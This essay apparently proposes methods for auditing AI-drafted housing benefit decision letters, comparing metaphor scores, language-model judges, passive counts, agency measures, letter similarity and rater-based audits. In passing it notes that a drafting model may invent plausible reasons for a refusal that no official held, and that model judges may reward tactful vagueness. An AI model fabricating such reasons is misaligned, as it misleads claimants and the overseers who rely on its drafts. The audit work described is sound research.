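People also disagree about the implicit forms. Agreement among the people labelling implicit mechanistic dehumanisation in English was 0.29, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A classifier trained on their majority vote learns a judgement that many of them didn't share. The researchers give the example of a post about one group looking the same as Turks and blending in among them, which might treat people as interchangeable or might just be an observation.

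### Processing as a metaphor

One later measure does cover a processing verb. Mendelsohn and Budak (2025), in *When People are Floods*, looked for seven kinds of metaphor in American tweets about immigration, such as water, vermin and war. Their examples of the commodity metaphor include migrants "being processed at the border", a phrase an immigration office might use without thinking.

Their score has two parts. A language model lists the metaphorical words of each kind, and the researchers divide the number by the logarithm of the text's length:

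> word score = number of metaphors / ln(number of words + 1)

One water metaphor in a six-word tweet gives 1 / ln 7, or 0.51. The method then adds the cosine similarity between the tweet and typical sentences for that metaphor, such as "they flood in". This second part can detect a metaphor that runs through a text without appearing in any single word. It also works on texts that never name a group, so it can at least produce a number for Letter A.

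That number would probably be low. Officials literally open and close cases, so the model would be right not to mark "closed" as a metaphor, even though the case has taken Ms Osei's place in the letter. If the model did mark it as a commodity metaphor, Letter A would have one metaphor in 37 words, for a word score of 1 / ln 38, or 0.27.

The best version of the score is also only moderately accurate. Given one tweet that at least 30% of the human raters called metaphorical and one that fewer did, it scores the first higher about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People who sympathised with immigrants used these metaphors too, sometimes to quote and criticise an opponent. So a high score for an office's letters would be a reason to look at its vocabulary, but wouldn't show that its staff were hostile.

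### Language models as judges

An office could also ask a general-purpose language model whether a letter is dehumanising. *Beyond Hate Speech* (Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues, 2025) tested four models in this role. The main test used 906 dehumanising posts and 906 others, and about half of the others were hateful in other ways. The models had to find the groups mentioned in each post and label the treatment of each group as blatantly dehumanising, subtly dehumanising or neither.

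The best judge was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. The table gives its results when it also had to explain its answers.

| Which of the judge's labels count as dehumanising | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant only | 85.8% | 84.6% |
| Blatant or subtle | 74.5% | 66.3% |

The second F1 is worse than it looks because half of the posts were dehumanising, so a judge that answered yes to everything would score 67% (50% precision and 100% recall). Claude's "subtle" label, which an auditor would rely on to find implicit dehumanisation, mostly added false alarms. In a harder test, where all the other posts were hateful too, Claude's accuracy fell from 77% to 53% when subtle cases counted as dehumanising.

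The judges' mistakes also varied by group. Claude was more likely to miss dehumanising posts about immigrants than about most other groups, and Mistral, a small French model, did badly on posts about refugees. An immigration office would want to check for these errors before using either model.

Saffari and colleagues ran the word-based measures from 2020 on the same posts, in a simplified form that scores one text at a time. Accuracy ranged from 48% to 54%, about the same as guessing, and the measure for denial of agency had an F1 of only 18%. This was a harsh test of methods that Mendelsohn and colleagues designed to analyse thirty years of a newspaper, but the results suggest they are unsuitable for grading individual letters.

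Newer models are far more capable, and some of these weaknesses may have gone. But a better model would still be limited by the researchers' instructions, which allowed judges to name only targets that appear word for word in the text. A judge that followed them would return an empty list for Letter A, and the letter would count as harmless. Letter C does contain a target, but nothing in it is dehumanising in the sense these judges had to look for. Some models that graded workplace emails scored tactful vagueness higher than detail, so a judge might rate Letter C above Letter B.

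### Counting passives and people

Grammatical measures come closer to capturing the wording that worries critics of official letters. PassivePy, a free program that finds passive sentences, labels each word's part of speech, works out how the words depend on each other, and applies five rules. One rule matches a form of "be" or "have" followed by a past participle, as in "was received". Another matches participles that follow a noun, as in "the evidence requested", a form that GPT-4o tends to use.

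Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Passiveness in Earnings Calls and Stock Returns*, used PassivePy on more than 100,000 calls in which company managers answered analysts' questions. They report that PassivePy agrees with human coders 98% of the time, wrongly flags 2.7% of sentences and misses 2.2%. On average, 6.5% of the sentences in a call were passive, and the share was below 16% in 99% of calls. All five sentences of Letter A are passive, so it would stand out in almost any collection.

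When passives are scarce, even small error rates can make a large share of the flagged sentences false positives. Suppose 65 of an office's 1,000 sentences are passive, and the error rates apply separately to active and passive sentences. PassivePy would find about 64 of the passives and wrongly flag about 25 active sentences, so more than a quarter of the sentences it flagged would be active. Benefit letters may be especially prone to false positives. "You are entitled to a written statement of reasons" has the form of a passive, and a parser could easily count it as one, although the sentence tells the recipient about a right.

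A high rate of passives can also have an innocent cause. Tao and colleagues found the highest rates in utilities, health care and energy, where much of what happens to a company depends on regulators and commodity prices. An office that reports other bodies' decisions might use more passives for the same reason.

PassivePy doesn't show whether a letter refers to its recipient, but a person can count those references by hand. In the table, which covers all five invented letters, each finite verb counts as one clause, "your" counts as a reference to Ms Osei, and "entitled" counts as an adjective. Letter D is cold but answers her explanation, and Letter E repeats every fact in her case without saying why she lost.

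| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless passives, out of all finite clauses | 6 of 6 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 10 |
| References to the recipient as a person | 0 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Clauses with the recipient as subject | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Does it say why her explanation failed? | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The counts flag Letter A. But C has no passives and mentions Ms Osei more often than B does, so any rule that passes B on those two counts must also pass C. B has slightly more clauses with her as the subject than C, but only because C has fewer things for her to do. E scores highest on this count and D ties with A for lowest, so an office that rewarded its drafting system for good scores would get more letters like E.

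*HumT DumT* (2025), a study of human-like language in model output, offers another reason to distrust Letter C's good marks. It argues that warmth from a language model is insincere and misleading because the model has neither understanding nor emotion. The office could fairly say that the apology was its own and that the model only typed it if someone there had decided to apologise.

### Agency without standing

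Mendelsohn and colleagues measured denial of agency with a verb list from Maarten Sap and colleagues' 2017 study of films. The list marks whether the subject of each of nearly 2,000 verbs has high or low agency, meaning control over their own actions. Someone who "searched for" something has high agency, and someone who "waited for" it has low agency. Riveter, a tool that Maria Antoniak and colleagues released in 2023, automates this kind of scoring. It identifies which words refer to the same person, finds the verbs attached to them and adds up the scores.

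Mendelsohn and colleagues took the main verb of each sentence and kept those whose subject was a member of the group:

> agency = high-agency verbs with the group as subject / all scored verbs with the group as subject

For Letter A, this is zero divided by zero. A program will usually skip such a text or call it neutral. Saffari and colleagues, for example, marked a post as neutral if it contained no verb from the list. A measure of denied agency can therefore miss the letter that leaves Ms Osei out entirely, while a letter that says she waited three weeks for her payslip would score worse.

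The two letters that do mention her differ very little. Her main verbs are "told" and "appeal" in Letter B and "are" and "appeal" in Letter C. The program doesn't count "You did not send the bank statement" because it is in a subordinate clause. If it did, it would look up "send" and ignore the "not".

Verbs also mean something different in office records than in films or newspapers. On the 2017 list, the subject of "needs" has low agency. That may be reasonable for a film character, but a housing benefit claim begins with "she needs help with her rent". "Refused" caused a similar problem in Saxena and colleagues' power scores for child-welfare notes.

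"You failed to provide the payslip" combines several of these problems. It does well on every measure in the table because it is active, addresses the recipient and makes her the subject. But her only act is to fail, as in the Universal Credit letter about habitual residence, and the office mentions that failure only to blame her.

A better count might look only at verbs of saying. In the study of research abstracts about generative AI, Poudyal sorted verbs into types such as acting, knowing and judging, and recorded a link when a named actor appeared up to six words before the verb. With a list containing "told", "explained" and "asked", the same rule would count Ms Osei as speaking once in Letter B, once in Letter E and never in A or C. This is clearly better because it separates B from C. But it would miss "the claimant's explanation" in Letter D, because "explanation" is a noun, and it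 would still pass E.

### Which word fits the gap

Other measures hide a word and use a language model to predict what could fill the gap. Dallas Card and colleagues developed this approach in 2022 for American political speeches about immigration. They hid the word for immigrants in each sentence and used BERT, an early language model, to estimate how likely metaphorical terms, such as the names of animals, were to appear in its place. The sum of those probabilities was the sentence's score. A sentence therefore scores high if the rest of its wording would suit cattle as well as people, even if it never mentions cattle.

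Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, turned this into a more general measure. They wanted to know how often researchers write about software as if it were a person, which is roughly the reverse of dehumanisation. Their program hides the word for the thing in question and compares the probability of human pronouns, such as "he" and "she", with that of non-human ones, such as "it":

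> *A*(*s*) = ln( *P*(human pronoun) / *P*(non-human pronoun) )

Here *s* is the sentence. A score of 0 means that the two kinds of pronoun are equally likely, and a score of 1 means that a human pronoun is about 2.7 times as likely as the other kind. The score for a whole text is the average over its sentences.

Two invented lines from a case note, with invented probabilities, show how this might work:

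- "[gap] rang on 10 February to say the employer had closed." If human pronouns have a probability of 0.60 and non-human ones 0.02, the score is ln 30, or 3.4.
- "[gap] was closed on 3 March." If the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.40, the score is ln 0.025, or −3.7.

The measure agrees fairly well with human judgement. Two of the researchers marked 400 sentences without seeing the scores, and the sentences they thought treated software as human were significantly more likely to have above-average scores. As expected for sentences about algorithms and networks, the average score in the random part of that sample was low, at −3.28, which means the model typically gave a non-human pronoun about 27 times the probability of a human one.

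The measure is a poor fit for decision letters, though, because they address the recipient as "you", and neither "she" nor "it" fits grammatically before "are important to us". Changing Letter C's line to "She is important to us" would solve the grammatical problem, but "it" would also fit there. The measure could then rate the line meant to be the kindest in the letter as rather dehumanising, perhaps correctly. Case notes suit the measure better because officials write them in the third person.

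A more basic problem with Letter A is that it has no word for Ms Osei that the auditor could hide. If the auditor hides "Case 4471-B" instead, "it" is the obvious replacement, but "it" is also the correct pronoun for a case. The score therefore doesn't show whether the writer is referring to a file or has put the file where a person should be. Van Leeuwen calls this substitution of file for person impersonalisation, and recognising it depends on knowing that there was a person to mention.

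The measure may be more useful for its original purpose. "The system has determined that the evidence is insufficient" would probably score as fairly human, because determining things is what officials do. An office could use the measure to find sentences in its letters where software is described as acting like an official, then check who made the decision.

### Comparing letters with each other

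Boilerplate is difficult to recognise in a single letter, because a sentence like "We have carefully considered your situation" looks personal until you see it in thousands of others. Detecting it requires comparing letters sent to different people.

One simple method cuts each letter into every possible run of five consecutive words within a sentence and compares the two sets:

> similarity = runs that appear in both letters / different runs that appear in either letter

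Suppose the office also stops Mr Lund's housing benefit, from 12 May, and sends him his own version of each letter. His versions of A and C differ from hers only in the name, case number and date. His version of B needs two new sentences about what he told the office and why the official didn't accept it. Assume that these are as long as the ones in her letter and share no five-word run with them. The table leaves out the greeting. Its last column adds the same appeal paragraph, of about 120 words and 100 five-word runs, to every letter.

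| Letter | Similarity of the two versions | With the appeal paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.97 |

This is the only measure here that puts Letter C at the bottom and Letter B clearly at the top. It uses no theory of dehumanisation and produces this ranking because a letter that responds to one person is hard to reuse for another.

The last column shows how easily required legal wording can cause a false alarm. With the appeal paragraph included, the two versions of Letter B are almost as similar as the two versions of Letter A are without it. A threshold that caught A without the paragraph might well catch B with it. Worse, the office could lower its score by cutting the explanation of appeal rights. The auditor should therefore remove the required wording before comparing letters. Someone independent of the office should approve the list of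 what to remove, or it may come to include sentences the law doesn't require, such as "We have carefully considered your situation".

Similar letters can also be fair, since similar cases deserve similar explanations. The similarity is suspicious only when the cases differ, and the letters alone aren't enough to tell whether they do.

The five-word method can miss stock phrases that a drafting system rewords from letter to letter. A language model might write that the office has "carefully considered your situation" in Ms Osei's letter and that it has "looked closely at your circumstances" in Mr Lund's. The two phrases share no run of five words. Sentence embeddings would help, since they give paraphrases similar vectors. Assenmacher and colleagues used them to check that their posts were varied, and found an average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) of about 0.8 between posts.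 Housing benefit letters would be much closer together than tweets whatever their quality, because they share a subject, so an office would need to compare them with good letters of the same kind.

Letter E would score well in a comparison of whole letters because most of it consists of facts about Ms Osei. An auditor could find its weakness by comparing individual sentences. "Having weighed all of this carefully, we concluded that you had not shown you were entitled" would fit every refusal the office sends, and it appears where the reason should be. If it appeared in hundreds of letters about different problems, it would be one of the first sentences to investigate. If the model worded it differently each time, comparing sentences might miss it, and the auditor would have to check Ms Osei's letter against her file.

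## How an auditor could test a drafting system

An auditor can check only a sample of letters against their files. The auditor has to pick the sample, decide beforehand what counts as a fault, and then work out which part of the drafting system caused each fault. No office appears to have published a procedure that does all this for decision letters, so the one here is a proposal. People have tried its parts separately in work on hospital messages, refugee decisions, social care records and business tenders, but nobody has tried them together.

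### Keeping every version

An auditor can't tell from the letter Ms Osei receives whether her explanation was first left out of an earlier note, the model's draft or the official's edit. For each case, the auditor should collect the recording or transcript of what the recipient said, the case note, the model's draft, the official's edited version and the sent letter. The auditor should also record which model, instructions and template the office was using that day.

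Some hospitals already keep records of this kind. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, assembled 146,681 sets of messages from three months at Stanford Health Care. Each set contained a patient's question, the model's draft and the clinician's reply. They dropped any set with a part missing. An auditor of benefit letters should instead count the incomplete sets, because a missing transcript may be the reason an explanation disappeared. Much of this is impossible if an office deletes its drafts, as Canada's immigration department does every day with Chinook's working material.

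### Choosing the cases

It is better to divide a housing office's letters by outcome, type of benefit and recipient group, then draw at random from each part, because a simple random sample might consist mostly of routine renewals. Chen and colleagues did this with medical specialties, keeping each at its normal share. An auditor who cares about a small group, such as refused claimants who needed an interpreter, should sample more than that group's share of letters and then adjust the totals to correct for it.

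The closest example of such a test is an audit of refugee decisions written by people. For the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Quality Performance in the Refugee Protection Division 2025* (2026), the law professor Paul Daly reviewed 70 randomly selected cases, balanced by region, language and outcome. He read each file and listened to the full hearing recording before judging the written decision. The recording is important because an auditor can't tell from the file alone what the note-taker left out.

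An auditor needs to report results for grants and refusals separately, because impersonal wording may be more common in refusals. Suppose an office used to omit the recipient's account from 10% of grants and 30% of refusals, and now omits it from 10% of grants and 40% of refusals. If 80% of its letters are grants, the overall share has risen only from 14% to 16%, which hides a ten-point rise among the people who most need an answer. Grants can also omit important findings. Daly found that some decisions granting refugee claims did not properly address whether the person feared persecution. Such omissions matter because a claimant who receives an award may need the office's findings when another official reassesses her.

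The auditor also needs letters from before the system arrived, because they may have been just as bad. The rules or the mix of claimants may have changed since then, so a stronger test has the system draft letters from old case files and compares them with the letters officials sent in the same cases. Yu, Mathew and Wang (2026), in *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing*, made this kind of comparison with a business tender that an organisation had already answered without their system. A model judged the system's answers at least as good as the organisation's in 40 of 55 sections. The researchers' own laboratory funded the study, so there is reason for some caution about the score, but the design would suit benefit letters. Raters should not know which letters a model drafted.

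### Six questions for each letter

Researchers have used rating sheets on AI-drafted text before. In *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, Lee, Richards and colleagues (2025) assessed whether 201 drafted replies to patients met the goals of good medical communication. The sheet proposed here consists of yes-or-no questions about standing.

| Question | Letter A | Letter B | Letter C |
|---|---|---|---|
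| 1. Does the recipient's name appear? | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Does the name of a responsible official or office appear? | No | No | No |
| 3. Does the recipient's own account appear? | No | Yes | No |
| 4. Does the office's answer to that account appear? | No | Yes | No |
| 5. Is the deciding fact specific to this case? | No | Yes | No |
| 6. Can the reader tell what to do next? | No | No | No |

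Letter B fails two questions. Its writer uses "I" but doesn't sign it, and it gives an appeal deadline without saying where to send the appeal. A real letter would normally have a letterhead and a paragraph on appeals, so raters should read the whole letter. For question 6, they should look for a step the reader can take, its deadline, and an address or form.

Questions 3 and 4 are separate because a letter can pass the first and fail the second. Letter E does this by repeating Ms Osei's explanation and then announcing a conclusion. Letter D is cold but passes both. Canadian judges have seen the same practice as Letter E's in decisions written without a language model. Canadian Lawyer quotes an appeal ruling, *Via Rail*, which held that officials do not give adequate reasons by "merely reciting the submissions and evidence of the parties and stating a conclusion".

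Raters need the file for questions 3 to 5 and a "not applicable" box for recipients who gave no explanation. They should tick it only after checking the transcript, since the note may have omitted the explanation. Some decisions also need very little explaining. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) gives the example of a driver caught on camera running a red light. For case notes, the auditor can drop question 6 and use question 2 to check that the note's author is identifiable.

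Adding up the answers would be a mistake, as the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Quality Performance in the Refugee Appeal Division 2025* (2026) shows. An outside reviewer assessed 70 appeal decisions on up to 17 criteria, scoring each criterion from 1 to 3. The general public could probably understand all of the decisions. But only 81% of those assessed on how they handled evidence against the result, the criterion closest to question 4, did so adequately. Even so, 94% of the decisions passed overall, because a decision needs an acceptable score on only 80% of its criteria and could therefore pass while ignoring the appellant's best evidence.

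The auditor should therefore publish a separate result for each question. A letter that fails question 3, 4 or 5 has a serious fault however well it does on the others.

### When raters disagree

Two people may answer the same question differently, so at least two should rate each letter without consulting each other. The share of letters on which they agree is a flattering figure, because they would sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa allows for this. Suppose a welfare adviser and a linguist answer question 4 for 100 letters:

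| | Linguist: yes | Linguist: no |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser: yes | 60 | 10 |
| Adviser: no | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 80 letters, or 0.80. Each of them answers yes 70% of the time. If they answered at random at that rate, both would answer yes for 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the letters and no for 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which makes 0.58 in all. Kappa is the agreement beyond luck as a share of the most there could be:

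> κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

People often call a value like this moderate. The two raters should discuss the 20 letters they disagreed on, rewrite the rule for question 4 and try it on new letters. Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree, if nearly every letter gets the same answer. If each rater answered yes for 90 letters and they still agreed on 80, kappa would be −0.11. The auditor should therefore report the table of answers as well as kappa.

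Broad questions about reasoning can produce much lower kappa values. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), people used a detailed five-point scale to rate how logical a model's answers were. Kappa was 0.10 between two human readers and 0.21 between a human and a model judge. Narrow yes-or-no questions should produce higher agreement, though nobody has tested these six.

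A panel needs welfare advisers and people who have claimed benefits as well as linguists. A linguist can help write the rules, for example by deciding whether "the claimant's explanation" counts as an account. A welfare adviser is more likely to know that a bank statement could have replaced the payslip, and so to notice when a letter omits that deciding fact. Someone who has claimed benefits is the best judge of question 6, especially if the auditor asks her to write down what she would do next.

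These groups may well disagree for good reasons. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies of drafted replies to patients. In one study, lay people's satisfaction did not necessarily match clinicians' ratings of the information and empathy. In another, five patient advisers and five doctors rated the drafts. Averaging the ratings from such a panel would hide the disagreement when advisers think a letter is correct but claimants can't use it.

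A language model would be a much cheaper rater, but it may flag the wrong faults. Chen and colleagues compared two versions of an automated checker with a physician on 100 drafted messages. The physician found faulty clinical reasoning in 54 messages, while the two versions found it in 43 and 36. The physician found faults in communication and readability in 16, while the two versions found them in 37 and 32. A benefit office using that checker might spend its time polishing sentences and overlook missing answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) similarly found that a model's grades for AI-written appeal rulings differed substantially from a human committee's. Newer models may be better raters, but the auditor should check one against the human panel before relying on it.

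### How many letters to read

Suppose 20% of refusal letters left out the recipient's account before the system arrived, and the office wants to know whether the share has risen to 30%. The usual formula for the number of letters needed from each period is:

> *n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. With shares of 0.20 and 0.30, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, which is just over 290, so the auditor needs 291 letters from each period.

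Only recipients who gave an account count towards the 291. If a quarter of recipients gave none, the auditor would need to draw 388 letters per period. Detecting a smaller rise, from 20% to 25%, would take about 1,090 letters per period. With seventy letters, the number in each Canadian refugee audit, an auditor could reliably detect a rise from 20% only if it reached about 41%. The board acknowledges that it did not design those audits to produce statistics. Reading seventy letters carefully can still show what kinds of fault exist, so an office could start there and use the results to plan the larger count.

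### Changing one fact about the person

An auditor needs a counterfactual test to show how the system would have treated Ms Osei if she had been a man. Comparing sent letters isn't enough, because no two real claimants differ in only one respect. Rickman's gender-swapped care records provide a method. Before scoring any summaries, Rickman ran three sentiment measures on the paired originals and dropped one that gave different scores to descriptions that differed only in gender. Rickman also adjusted the results for the number of words compared, since a thousand comparisons at the usual threshold would produce about 50 false differences.

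To test decision letters, the auditor would run both versions of a file through the system several times and apply the six questions to each draft. Raters should not be told which version a draft came from, though the letter itself may reveal it. The auditor should also report how often the drafts for both versions fail, because a comparison between groups would miss those failures.

Gender is usually the easiest attribute to swap. Nationality can change what the law requires, as it may in the habitual residence test for Universal Credit, so the auditor should swap only between nationalities with the same rights. In an asylum claim, nationality is part of the evidence, so changing it would create a different case. A disability may also justify some differences. Adding hearing loss to Ms Osei's file shouldn't affect the office's answer about the payslip, but it might rightly change how the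 office offers to contact her.

To test the effect of language, the auditor could write her explanation of 10 February in fluent English, in hesitant English and as an interpreter's translation, keeping the facts the same. A summariser might omit the hesitant version more often because it is harder to condense, and a test that only swapped names would not detect this.

### What officials change

Offices with a drafting system will point out that an official reviews the drafts. An auditor can use computer logs to check how often officials use those drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found from logs at a New York health system that 75 staff used about 19% of their AI drafts. In the Dutch hospital study *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians started from the draft for 58% of 919 messages, but only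 43% of those replies kept more than a tenth of the draft's text.

According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, researchers commonly measure edit distance, the number of changes that turn the draft into the final text. Edit distance doesn't show which sentences the official kept. An official who deletes a line of sympathy may score the same as one who deletes the reason for the decision.

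*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compares drafts with clinicians' replies sentence by sentence. Software checks each sentence of a clinician's reply for matching content in the draft. The clinician would have had to add anything without a match and delete whatever remains in the draft. The software agreed with expert annotators 96% of the time. The researchers also had three clinicians answer the same 40 messages, because two competent people will write different replies even without a model. A benefit office could do the same with three officials.

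The auditor would then label each sentence as sympathy, reason, answer, next step or required wording, and count how much of each officials keep. The auditor should leave the required wording out of that count. In a second tender that Yu and colleagues studied, 26% of the ten-word sequences in the finished document were already in the blank form. Once they removed that text, only 7.9% of the system's answers had survived in the finished document.

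It is hard to predict which parts of a draft officials would keep. In one trial that Hu and colleagues reviewed, some doctors kept a draft's pleasantries and rewrote its substance. In the Dutch hospital study, by contrast, a clinician added both the warmth and the first person. The model had drafted "it would be best to send the stool" after three weeks. The clinician wrote "I would advise you" to wait four, and expressed hope that the patient had recovered a bit.

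The auditor should also check that each remaining sentence has a source. *What's Going On With Me* traced 860 sentences in GPT-4's letters to patients and found that about 72% came from the hospital's discharge letters, while the model had added 24%. Extra medical information may help a patient, but a sentence added to a decision letter, such as "We carefully considered your evidence", may describe something nobody did.

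Tracing sentences does not show whether reviewers notice what is missing. A simulation by Biro and colleagues suggests a way to test reviewers. They gave 20 doctors 18 drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts with no edits, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. *For the record*, a review of automated clinical notes, suggests that omissions are particularly hard to catch.

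An office could give its officials full files and AI-drafted decisions for 18 invented cases, with the claimant's explanation removed from four of the drafts. The number of explanations the officials put back would directly measure how well their review, the safeguard the office relies on, catches such omissions. The office should run this test as a training exercise, never with real claimants.

### Tracing a fault to its source

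If the system drafts Letter A for Ms Osei, the auditor should first check whether the model received her explanation. Yu and colleagues did a similar check for 70 shortcomings in their first tender. In 48 cases the missing information was nowhere in the system's sources, so a better model would not have helped. In 15 the system had the information but didn't use it, and the other seven concerned optional detail.

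The auditor can then rerun the case and change the model, the instructions, the template or the source notes while keeping everything else the same. Each version needs several runs because the output varies. Yu and colleagues' system once found 404, 280 and 340 cells to fill in on three passes through the same file. The results for Ms Osei might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| What the auditor changes | Drafts with her explanation, out of 20 |
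|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| A different model | 0 |
| Instructions to include every explanation and answer it | 0 |
| A template with a section headed "What you told us" | 0 |
| The full transcript of her call in place of the note | 9 |
| The full transcript and the new template | 19 |

The first three changes fail because the note doesn't contain her explanation, so the system needs the transcript. Even with the transcript, drafts that use the old template omit her explanation about half the time. The auditor finds this only by testing the template again with the transcript in place. Changing one part at a time from the original system would have suggested that the template was harmless. Four parts with two versions each give 16 combinations, few enough to run them all on a handful of cases. If her explanation is in the draft but not in the sent letter, the official removed it and these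 tests are unnecessary.

The format of a model's instructions can have unintended effects on its answers. Yu and colleagues changed one set of notes for the model from ordinary prose to nested labels, with the client's details at the top. The number of answers that properly addressed the question fell from 23 of 31 to 15 of 31, and more than twice as many faulty answers opened with the client as the subject. A benefit office that puts "Case 4471-B" in a label at the top of its instructions might get more sentences about the case.

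Banning a phrase may not remove it either. Yu and colleagues named two unwanted kinds of opening in their instructions, and those two accounted for 25 of the 26 remaining faults. They conclude that naming a construction concentrates it. But they had named those two because they were the ones left over, so the ban may have failed to remove them rather than made them more common. They got better results by telling the model to write its first sentence, delete everything that came from the client's question, and start again if nothing specific remained. Acceptable answers rose from 5 of 40 to 27 of 40. A model drafting decision letters could delete everything that would fit another claimant's letter and check whether a reason is left.

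### What current evaluations omit

Governments already test some of these systems, but mostly for other things.

| Evaluation | What it checks | Which of the six questions it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Home Office pilot of asylum summaries | Time, accuracy, missing information, users' confidence, quality of decisions | Perhaps 3, if a specialist notices a missing explanation |
| Nevada's contract for appeal rulings | Whether the outcome is correct | None |
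| Department for Education's test of its drafting tool | Match with expected answers | Perhaps 6 |
| *From Values to Benchmarks* | Facts, honesty, bias, energy, cost, training data, simplification, summaries | None |
| The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's audits | The quality of people's hearings and reasons | Roughly 3, 4 and 5 |

Only the Canadian audits look closely at whether the reasons given for a decision address the person's case, and they don't test a drafting system. British councils have a similar gap. In *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*, Eichler (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute's study of transcription tools found that assessments prioritised efficiency over outcomes for people.

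An outcome test like Nevada's can miss large differences in reasoning. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested three methods of using models to assess cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Always answering "violation" would have been right 77% of the time. Two methods did exactly that well and the third got one more case right, but the scores that law students and model judges gave for reasoning differed markedly between methods.

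The Dutch benchmark comes from the City of Amsterdam and its university partners, who asked nine of the city's experts what a government should want from a model. Most of those who answered gave inclusion the highest rating. The benchmark measures inclusion with quiz questions that invite stereotypes and with simulated hiring decisions, and reports bias by age, disability, gender and origin. It tests summarization on news articles translated into Dutch. Its simplification test is closer to an office's work because it includes 1,311 pairs of sentences from Amsterdam's communications, but a single sentence can't show whether a letter answers the person it is addressed to.

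The benchmark's honesty test has 530 prompts that a model should not simply answer, some because they lack necessary information. A drafting system faces the same problem when a file contains no reason for a refusal. It can say that the reason is missing or invent a plausible one. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored highest in the benchmark on facts and lowest on honesty, so an office that chose by factual score could have picked the model most likely to invent a reason.

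The researchers recommend using the benchmark to draw up a shortlist. They leave open whether good bias scores lead to fairer treatment in benefits processing, or whether each office has to measure bias in its own work. Rickman's results support local measurement, since two models of similar size and age treated the same care records very differently.

### Gaming, abuse and privacy

Any office that knows the questions can write letters to pass them. Adding a signature and an address for appeals would raise Letter C from one yes to three, matching Letter D, but Ms Osei would still not know why she lost her benefit. Adding sympathy would not raise the score because none of the questions covers it. A more serious danger is that a model will answer her explanation with reasons that no official had in mind. The office could prevent this by having the official record the reason in a sentence before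 the model drafts the letter, so that the auditor can compare it with the letter.

Naming officials can expose them to threats, particularly after refusals in a small town. An office's name therefore satisfies Question 2 if the letter says how to reach the office and the office can trace who made the decision. "Housing benefit team, decision maker 12" would be enough, because the recipient needs someone who has to answer her and gains little from knowing that person's surname.

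A third complaint is that some passives, such as "Your form was received on 10 February", are clearer than the active sentences that would replace them. The sheet doesn't count passives against a letter.

Privacy law is a harder obstacle, because these files describe illnesses, debts and violence. Moon and colleagues ran their models locally for this reason. They also worked with staff at the child-welfare agency, removed personal information and did not publish the raw notes. An auditor could bring advisers and former claimants into the office under a duty of confidentiality and publish only the totals. Outsiders who weren't admitted could still test the system with invented files if the office let them run it.

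Removing personal details can also spoil the audit. If the office blacks out the employer's closure and the missing bank statement, raters can no longer tell whether the deciding fact was specific to the case, and Letter B would pass only question 1, as Letter C does. It is better to replace details than to delete them, by giving Ms Osei another surname and her employer another trade.
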